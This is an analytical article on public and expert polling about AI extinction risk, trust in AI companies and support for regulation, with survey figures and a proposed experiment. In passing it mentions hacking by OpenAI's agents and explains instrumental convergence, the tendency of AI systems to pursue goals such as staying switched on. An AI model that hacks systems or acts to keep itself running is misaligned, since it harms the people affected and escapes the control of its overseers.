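It's harder to explain why "likely" got 53% in one poll and 27% in another. "Destroy humanity" is vaguer than "go extinct", and some people may take it to mean ruining human relationships or society. The Argument also interviewed registered voters rather than all adults, and pollsters differ in the answers they offer and whether they set a deadline. A pollster could measure the effect of the wording by giving each version to a random half of one sample.

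Polls also find more concern when their questions use milder wording. In late September, 73% of respondents in Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) said they were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. In the poll behind The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about two-thirds saw a moderate risk.

CNN's 88% is probably so high largely because people had to say whether they were concerned (88%) or excited (12%), with no answer in between. The Yeshiva World's *AI ANXIETY* (2026) reports that on a similar question about the rapid growth of AI, three-quarters felt more fearful than hopeful. Pew, by contrast, lets people say that they are equally concerned and excited, and 37% did. If those people had been forced to choose and had split like everyone else (52 concerned to 9 excited), Pew's 52% would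 have become about 84%.

Naming a particular cause also makes people worry more. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 43% were concerned about the human race ending for any reason, but 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it, which is illogical because nuclear weapons are one of the possible reasons. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people find a detailed story more believable than a general one that includes it. Something similar may have happened in March 2026, when YouGov found 41% concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, and a few weeks later found 45% concerned that AI would. The gap is small enough to be chance, but AI is a technology, so the first number should have been at least as high as the second.

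The order of the questions made less difference than critics had expected. In its first April 2023 poll, YouGov mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity" before asking about extinction, and some people complained that this put the idea in respondents' heads. In the second poll, YouGov dropped the lead-in, asked about eight other threats alongside AI, and let people say that extinction by AI was impossible. Concern was again 46%. YouGov also tried three wordings of a question about a six-month pause in AI development, one of which included the case against a pause. Support was 57%, 61% and 60%.

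### How firm is the worry?

Many people who say they are concerned about extinction seem not to think about it much. In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed about 2,400 American adults and estimated that 72% worried little or not at all in their daily lives about AI. When it asked for the most likely cause of human extinction, only about 4% chose AI. The survey predates AI agents, and people have heard far more about the subject since, but in later polls people rank their fears in much the same order.

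In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 people to pick up to three causes most likely to make humans extinct. Nuclear war got 55%, climate change 34%, a pandemic 26% and an asteroid 22%. Robots and AI got 16%, one point more than volcanoes and tsunamis. Two months earlier, 43% had said they were concerned about AI ending the human race, so most who worry about it presumably worry more about something else.

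They also worry more about other things AI might do. These figures are from YouGov's poll of spring 2026:

| Possible result of AI | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading video and audio deepfakes | 63% | 81% |
| Less human oversight of decisions | 57% | 80% |
| Loss of personal privacy | 54% | 81% |
| Replacement of human jobs | 45% | 76% |
| Harmful weapons | 44% | 72% |
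| Help for criminals | 39% | 69% |
| End of the human race | 18% | 45% |

Human oversight ranks near the top of the public's priorities for AI. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. They may have been thinking less about rogue AI than about a computer rejecting their insurance claim, since people can dislike machines making decisions without believing that AI could cause human extinction.

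Fear for jobs has grown faster than fear of extinction. In March 2026, 70% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% in April 2025 (Quinnipiac University, 2026). *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll in which 56% of voters thought AI hurt job creation and 21% thought it helped. In the same poll, 63% thought AI hurt privacy and 13% thought it helped.

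The public also expects some good from AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) combines two surveys of about 1,300 adults each, one from February and March and one from June and July. In the earlier survey, 57% expected AI to help medical research over the next ten years and 16% expected it to do harm. In the later one, 69% expected it to harm privacy and 58% expected it to harm employment. Neither survey covered extinction.

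### Votes and habits

Believing in a risk is different from its salience, meaning how much it is on people's minds compared with other issues. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of the voters who thought extinction likely, or 25% of all voters, left AI out of their top two.

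One explanation is that they don't really believe it. It is easy to say "likely" to a pollster, and a voter who truly expected everyone to die would presumably rank it above the price of petrol. Jain thinks the danger stays theoretical for people until they see it in their own lives, and that opinion could then move quickly. But a voter may also believe the danger is real and see no way to vote on it. The AP-NORC poll found that few Americans think either party is better at handling AI. A truck driver in Minnesota, whose main worry was his job, told the Associated Press that people relate to the film *Terminator*, then added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

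Three months after The Argument's poll, and just after Coxon's resignation, 64% of registered voters told CNN that AI and data centres would be a very important factor in the midterm elections. This isn't comparable with the 6% in The Argument's poll, which counted only voters who put AI among their top two issues, whereas CNN's respondents could call any number of issues very important. CNN's question also included data centres, which can matter to voters who don't fear extinction because they raise electricity bills and spoil views.

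Annenberg's surveys suggest that data centres account for much of the new political energy. Annenberg interviewed the same 1,241 people twice, four months apart. Opposition to new data centres in their own area rose from 49% to 61%, but the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 39%, a change that could be due to chance.

People may support strict rules on AI without fearing catastrophe. Engagious (2026), an opinion research company, tested messages about AI policy and found that respondents supported six proposed measures whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Concerns about fraud, jobs and privacy seem to be enough. Strong support for regulating AI therefore doesn't show that voters believe the warnings about extinction.

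Worry doesn't seem to keep many people from using AI. BetaNews' *Half of Americans think AI is a threat, the other half don't* (2025) describes a 2025 poll in which 64% planned to avoid AI in their own lives for as long as possible. Yet YouGov's spring 2026 poll found that only 26% never used it and 37% used it at least weekly, up from 32% in June 2025. Near-daily use did fall between Annenberg's two surveys, from 22% to 16%. Fear is an unlikely cause, since people's expectations of AI hadn't got worse. The timing may have contributed, because the second survey took place in summer, when students and teachers have less to do.

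### Party, age and use

In 2023 liberals and conservatives were about equally afraid of AI ending humanity, but by September 2026 they were 17 points apart. Other polls that autumn also found a gap between Democrats and Republicans. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast.

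The gap between Democrats and Republicans was opening before Trump called the warnings a hoax, though his remark may have widened it. In March 2026, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned about a technology ending humanity. Democrats may have become more suspicious of AI because its owners grew close to a Republican president, or they may be more willing to see any industry as dangerous. The polls can't separate these explanations.

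The gap between parties also depends on the question. When YouGov let people choose three causes of extinction in August 2025, more Republicans (18%) than Democrats (12%) picked AI. This doesn't necessarily mean Democrats were less worried about AI, because 56% of them used one of their choices on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans. Clearer Thinking, which looked at 16 worries about AI in 2026, found that political views had no significant effect on a person's overall level of concern. Its statistical model explained only 8% of the variation between people, so politics, sex and age are poor predictors of how afraid of AI someone is.

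Older people appear to be more uneasy than the young about AI in general but less inclined to think it will end humanity. In April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, against 30% of those over 65. But in spring 2026, when YouGov asked how people felt about advances in AI, 39% of the youngest group and 53% of the oldest picked "concerned". Older people may doubt predictions of apocalypse because they have seen earlier ones fail, though in 2023 they were just as worried as the young about nuclear war.

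People who use AI have a better opinion of it than those who don't, but they are more likely to worry that it will end humanity. In Annenberg's summer survey, 29% of heavy users expected AI to have good effects on the country and 29% expected bad ones, while among people who had never used it, 9% expected good effects and 54% bad ones. In a 2023 YouGov survey, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI had this concern, compared with 36% of people overall.

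Frequent users may be more worried because they have noticed how capable AI is becoming. They are also younger, and younger people were more worried, so age probably explains part of the difference. Either way, the result doesn't fit the idea that people fear extinction mainly because they don't understand how the technology works.

### Outside the United States

Americans are among the people most worried about AI. When Pew surveyed 25 countries in the spring of 2025, half of Americans and half of Italians were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 16% of South Koreans.

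In April 2026, King's College London (2026) surveyed 2,000 people in Britain aged 16 and over. It found that 41% were afraid of AI, 48% would rather avoid technologies based on it, and 24% thought it was positive for humanity. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* found that worry was rising by September.

These questions are about AI in general. In early 2024, Alexander Saeri, Michael Noetel and colleagues at the University of Queensland asked 1,141 Australians about a statement closer to the warnings themselves. About 80% agreed that the world should give preventing human extinction by AI the same priority as preventing pandemics and nuclear war, which is nearly what the Center for AI Safety's statement says. A person can agree with that and still think extinction very unlikely. People also tend to agree with statements that pollsters put to them, so the 80%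 figure probably overstates support.

No pollster seems to have asked YouGov's extinction question in the same words across many countries, so it's unclear whether South Koreans are less afraid of extinction or just like technology more.

### What AI researchers think

The best-known survey of AI researchers is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts published in January 2024. They surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents thought there was at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

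The median researcher put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power in the next hundred years at 5%, while the mean estimate was 14.4%. A few very high estimates can produce this difference. If ten researchers answered 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 20% and 85%, a newspaper could accurately report that their median was 5%, that their mean was 14.4%, or that four of the ten gave at least 10%.

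Researchers were as sensitive to wording as everybody else. One group estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similar loss of power in any way, and their median was 5%. Another group estimated the chance that this would happen because people couldn't control AI, and their median was 10%. The second event is a narrower case of the first, so it can't be more probable. Experts, too, seem to find a detailed story more believable, and their percentages deserve less trust than their precision suggests.

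Researchers are nevertheless much more optimistic about AI than the public. In 2024 Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts. Over the next 20 years, 56% of the experts but only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States. 15% of the experts were more concerned than excited, compared with 51% of the public. In Grace's survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

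Cian O'Donovan, Jack Stilgoe and colleagues at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, and only about 3% gave existential risk as their main worry, which seems to contradict the findings above. Critics of the warnings can cite this result to show that company heads disagree with their own field, while those who give the warnings can cite Grace.

Both results can be right. Of the ten researchers in the example, the one who answered 85% would certainly name extinction as the main worry, and the one who answered 20% might. The two who said 10% might well name disinformation, because they think it is already happening and close to certain to get worse. Similarly, 86% of Grace's respondents said AI spreading false information deserved substantial concern, more than said so about any other danger she listed.

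O'Donovan's survey is the better guide to what researchers spend their time worrying about, while Grace's is better for learning whether they think a catastrophe could happen. A 5% chance of losing eight billion people equals an expected 400 million deaths, so someone who ranked dangers by expected deaths would put extinction first even at 5%. Few people rank their worries this way, even if they use mathematics in their work.

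*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, found that they fell into two camps, one seeing AI as a tool people can control and the other as an agent they may be unable to control. Even so, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. The least worried experts were the least familiar with ideas like this.

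Field's result suggests that some experts dismiss the danger without knowing the main arguments for it. But they may not know the arguments because they already dismiss the danger, since people who worry about AI are more likely to read about AI safety than people who think the worry is silly. His sample is also so small that replacing a few dozen volunteers could have changed the result.

### Who answers

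The results of researcher surveys depend on who replies, and about 15% of the people Grace and colleagues contacted did. At least 38% of those respondents put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or higher. The share among everyone contacted would be about 6% if all the non-respondents put the chance below 10%, and over 90% if they all put it at 10% or higher. Neither extreme is believable, but researchers who fear AI may be keener to answer a long questionnaire about its future, and those who find the subject absurd may give up halfway. Grace and colleagues offered payment, which should have brought in some people with no strong feelings.

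Polls of the public have a different weakness. YouGov draws its samples from people who have signed up to take surveys and weights them to resemble the population, but some of those people click answers without reading. When Pew tested a sample of this kind in 2022, 12% of adults under 30 claimed to have a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. Careless answers like these could inflate the number of young people who say they fear extinction.

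In YouGov's April 2023 poll, a quarter of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end the human race, and one in ten were concerned about all nine threats on the list. Some of that last group may be sincerely worried, but the rest were probably agreeing with whatever they were shown, and they are all counted in the 46% concerned about AI. Careless answers matter less for the trend, since each poll should contain roughly the same share of them.

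Very few surveys cover the people who would have to act on a warning. Sophia Hatz, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues surveyed about 500 local officials in the United States in 2022 and about 500 in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. The officials expected AI to increase surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, and many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about it. Most favoured government oversight, and support among Republicans grew to a majority between the two surveys. But local officials don't regulate frontier AI companies, and their main fears were close to those of ordinary voters.

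The evidence on national legislators' views comes mostly from lists of signatures. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed a statement by the campaign group ControlAI that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security. Parliament's two houses have about 1,450 members, and nobody knows how many of the others disagreed with the statement and how many never read it.

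## Does the public believe the people who warn?

The most direct evidence of whether people believe those who warn about AI is a poll *Politico* published on 16 September 2026, eight days after Coxon resigned. Public First, a London polling firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September.

About half of the poll's respondents thought AI leaders are sincere when they say the technology could kill humanity, according to The Express Tribune. Another 26% thought such statements were marketing, meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important. The poll's margin of error was 2.2 percentage points, so those who thought the leaders were sincere clearly outnumbered those who suspected marketing.

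Most respondents (63%) also saw a real danger: 17% called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Some news reports rounded the total up to two-thirds, but Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* also gives 63%.

### What the 26% leaves out

About half of Americans said they think the warnings are honest, and 26% suspect marketing. Roughly a quarter said neither, and many of them probably didn't know. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, therefore goes too far in concluding that the public is mostly "buying what AI leaders are saying", since not everyone outside what he calls the "loud minority" of sceptics believes the warnings.

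Critics also suspect motives other than marketing. Someone who thinks Altman wants rules that would shut out startups, or wants to distract people from lost jobs, distrusts his warnings but may not call them marketing. Suspicion of political influence may be more common. Tech Oversight (2026), which campaigns for tighter control of technology companies, commissioned a poll of 1,800 people about events where industry leaders meet policymakers. Of those polled, 42% said that such events let the companies exert undue influence, and 35% said that they let policymakers hear the industry's concerns. The question wasn't about AI warnings, and a campaign group may choose wording that suits it, but the result suggests that a poll offering marketing as the only bad motive would miss many suspicious people.

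People who think the leaders are sincere may still think they are biased or wrong. Many people presumably think the leaders are partly sincere and partly selling something. A choice between belief and marketing doesn't let these people give their full view.

Some people probably also think that the companies are using a real danger to sell their products. While 26% of respondents suspected marketing, only 22% saw a very small risk or none, so even if all of the 22% suspected marketing, four points would remain. That difference is within the range of chance, but it would be odd if everyone who saw little or no risk also suspected marketing.

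Many respondents were also judging the motives of people they knew little about. In Tech Oversight's poll, 44% had no opinion of Altman, while only 18% had none of Mark Zuckerberg. Altman was better known by September, but the term "AI leaders" still covers Altman, Amodei and Musk, whose records differ a good deal. Among people who had an opinion, Altman was slightly less unpopular than Zuckerberg (46% favourable to 41%). This gap is not good evidence that Altman's warnings helped him, because Americans had many years of experience with Facebook to hold against Zuckerberg.

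The timing of the *Politico* poll may also have affected the answers. Public First began interviewing the day after Amodei called for a slowdown and Altman and Musk agreed with him. People may have found the warnings more sincere that weekend because they came with a proposal to slow down, and may have changed their minds when the companies kept building.

Trump had played down the danger, but 60% of those who voted for him in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris's voters. The two groups were equally likely to call the end of humanity almost certain. Among Trump's voters, 44% wanted a pause in development and 40% wanted it to continue. Most of Trump's voters therefore hadn't accepted his reassurance, which makes it less likely that people simply adopt the view of whoever they trust.

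### Worried about AI and wary of its makers

Quinnipiac University asked about trust instead of motives in a poll published two weeks later. In that poll, 45% of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had little, 21% had some and 3% had a lot. Yet 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned.

At least 47% of Americans are both worried and distrustful, because the 73% who are concerned and the 74% with little or no trust add up to 147%. The overlap would be about 54% if worry and distrust were unrelated, and could be as high as 73% if everyone who worried also distrusted the leaders. Distrust of AI executives therefore doesn't stop people from fearing what those executives warn about.

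In one poll, about half of Americans thought the leaders were sincere, but in the other only 24% trusted them even somewhat. If both polls are roughly right, at least a quarter of Americans think the leaders mean what they say and still don't trust them.

People can reasonably believe a warning and still distrust the person who gives it. In 1995 the management researchers Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman argued that people trust someone they consider able, well-meaning and honest. A bus driver who announces that his brakes are failing and keeps driving is being honest, but his passengers may trust him less because they believe him.

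A poll on trust is a poor substitute for a poll on sincerity. Many of the 74% may distrust the companies because they believe the companies' warnings, so critics can't cite that figure as proof that the public thinks the warnings are insincere. Nor can the companies claim much of an endorsement from the half who think they are sincere, if those same people want someone else to be in charge.

### Fear that doesn't come from the companies

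People might combine worry with distrust because they never needed the companies to tell them that AI was dangerous. In 2015, before OpenAI existed, Monmouth University found that 44% of Americans were worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race. Some of them had probably heard the well-publicised warnings from Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking, but no frontier AI company could have been marketing a chatbot to them. By January 2023, two months before the pause letter, the share had risen to 55%.

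Engagious found something similar when it tested messages about AI policy in August 2026. The first set gave other people's warnings as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Engagious concluded that these messages failed to make a plausible case for concern, although the same respondents liked the policies. If warnings from prominent people were the main source of the public's fear, repeating them should have worked better. But this was a consultancy's test of written messages, and a paraphrased warning may have much less effect than Coxon's own words.

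This explanation accounts for the level of concern better than it accounts for the recent rise among liberals, who became much more worried between 2023 and 2026. The warnings, the hacking by OpenAI's agents, or AI's growing capabilities may have changed their minds.

### Distrust that feeds the fear

Distrust might itself make people worry about AI. Someone who thinks AI executives are greedy and careless has good reason to expect them to build something dangerous, whatever they say about it.

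Research on other technologies gives this idea some support. Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich (2000) asked people about 25 hazards, including nuclear power and pesticides. When people knew little about a hazard, those who trusted the authorities managing it thought it less risky. When they knew a lot, trust made no significant difference, presumably because they could judge the hazard for themselves.

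Most people know little about how AI training works, so trust should matter a great deal. The theory also predicts that distrust will frighten uninformed people more than well-informed ones, but in YouGov's polls, people who said they knew a great deal about AI were more worried about extinction than the average American. Distrust therefore can't be the whole explanation unless people greatly overestimate how much they know.

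It is also hard to tell whether people's trust or their view of the risk came first. Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon (2005) found that British people's general feeling about genetically modified food explained much of the link between their trust in regulators and the risks they saw. People who disliked the food distrusted the regulators and expected harm. The same may be true of people who dislike AI because it writes bad poems or raises their electricity bills.

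People may fear AI companies as well as the machines. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. "Humans" could mean terrorists or foreign governments, but respondents could also have been thinking of the companies' owners. If many were, they are worried about something the executives rarely mention, and Altman's warnings about rogue AI could leave them neither persuaded nor annoyed.

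Blue Rose Research (2026), a firm that polls mainly for Democrats, found that voters were suspicious when leaders in government and the technology industry told them that AI's economic gains would benefit everyone. In the same research, 79% were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from losing their jobs to AI. Executives may therefore be believed more when they say something alarming than when they say something comforting. That would fit the old finding that people discount a statement less when it seems to hurt the person making it, but two polls that asked about different subjects are not enough to show it.

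### Believing the warning but not the cure

People may also accept that AI is dangerous but reject the companies' claim to be the right ones to make it safe. Most of the public's views on regulation fit this well. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, 30% wanted American companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.

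The British have similar views. TechRound reports that 89% of people in a nationally representative survey supported an independent regulator with the power to enforce its decisions. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, ran the survey.

The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) found much the same in the United States. The firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults for it between 29 September and 5 October. About three-quarters wanted strong regulation, closer to the way governments control medicines than to self-regulation by the industry. The institute had a clear interest in the result because it was about to call for a ban on superintelligence. But Quinnipiac, which has no such campaign, found even more support for independent standards a year later.

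These large majorities are weaker evidence than they seem. People want independent inspections of airlines, restaurants and lifts without assuming that pilots and cooks are dishonest. Someone who fully trusted Amodei could still support outside testing, as he does. Respondents also gave up nothing by accepting slower development, unless they wanted better chatbots sooner.

The demand for regulation predates the warnings of September 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March, and 65% already thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents. In earlier Quinnipiac University polls, the share who said the government wasn't doing enough rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026. Over the same period, the share who thought businesses weren't open enough about their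 use of AI rose from 73% to 76%.

### Whom people trust instead

People generally have more confidence in universities than in companies when it comes to AI. In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans how much confidence they had in various organisations to develop AI in the public's best interest. About half had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers and in the US military, and Facebook came last. Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Queensland found a similar order in a 2023 survey of more than 17,000 people in 17 countries. Respondents had the most confidence in universities, research institutions and defence organisations, and the least in governments and commercial companies.

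If this carries over to warnings, Hinton and Bengio should be more convincing than Altman. But people were saying whom they would trust to build or govern AI. They could easily trust a professor's judgement about danger without wanting him to run a company, or the other way round.

Many experts distrust AI companies too, so this distrust isn't just a result of ignorance. When Pew surveyed both groups in 2024, 59% of the public and 55% of AI experts had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Among the experts, 60% of those at universities held this view, compared with 39% of those in business. People in business may know the companies better, or they may be reluctant to think badly of their employers.

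In surveys by Gallup and Bentley University, the share of Americans who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then fell to 27% in 2026. Gallup (2026) reports that attitudes to AI cooled most among young adults. The question covers every business that uses AI, including a bank with a chatbot, so it is only a rough guide to how people see Anthropic or OpenAI.

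In Britain, YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that most people had a negative opinion of AI firms, though tobacco and gambling firms were far more unpopular. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reports that three in five aren't fans of AI firms. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026), published in August, before Coxon resigned, described surveys in Europe and the United States that also found distrust of technology executives.

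YouGov also had an AI interviewer ask more than 1,200 British adults what they would say to the heads of the biggest AI companies. Many found AI useful for everyday work but worried about trust, control and misuse. They had these worries even though they were probably friendlier to AI than most people, since they had agreed to be interviewed by one.

Distrust of companies hasn't made people trust politicians. In the AP-NORC poll of October 2026, 67% of Americans disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, as Ortutay and Sanders reported. A poll of likely voters in May 2025, summarised by the campaign group Public Citizen, found that 53% trusted state and local leaders more than Congress to regulate AI.

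When a Fox News poll asked voters who should oversee AI, 61% chose some part of government, with 26% choosing state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. The technology industry got 28%, more than any other single option, but only because the government vote was split three ways. That is still a surprisingly high figure for an industry whose leaders hardly anyone trusts a lot. Some of the 28% may think that engineers are more competent than Congress.

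### How a pollster could find out

The explanations for why people are both worried and distrustful predict different results, so a pollster could test them by randomly dividing a large sample into three groups. One group would read a warning from the head of an AI company. Another would read a true report that an AI company had deceived its customers about something unrelated to safety, such as prices. The third, a comparison group, would read nothing. Everyone would then estimate how likely AI is to cause human extinction.

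| What people read | If the fear comes from elsewhere | If distrust feeds the fear | If people believe the warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company head's warning | Little change | Little change | Fear rises |
| A report that a company deceived customers | Little change | Fear rises | Little change |

People may believe the warnings but doubt that AI companies can deal with the danger. The last column tests only the first part of this idea. To test the second, the pollster would also need to ask whether the companies can keep their models under control. YouGov's *How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) asked the British public in September whether AI companies could control their models and stop people from using them to hack confidential data. Asking the same people whether they believe the warnings would show how many hold both views.

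The weakness of this experiment in 2026 is that almost everyone has already heard that AI might kill them, so one more warning may change nothing even if earlier ones had a large effect. Interviewing the same people several times would help, especially if a resignation or an accident happened between two interviews. If people lost trust in the companies before they became afraid, distrust would be the more likely cause.

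Pollsters could ask better questions about motive by naming particular speakers instead of "AI leaders" and letting people choose several motives instead of one. They should also let some respondents answer in their own words, since people may suspect a motive that the pollster didn't think to list. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* (2026) used this approach in spring 2026 to find out which AI companies Americans trust and why.
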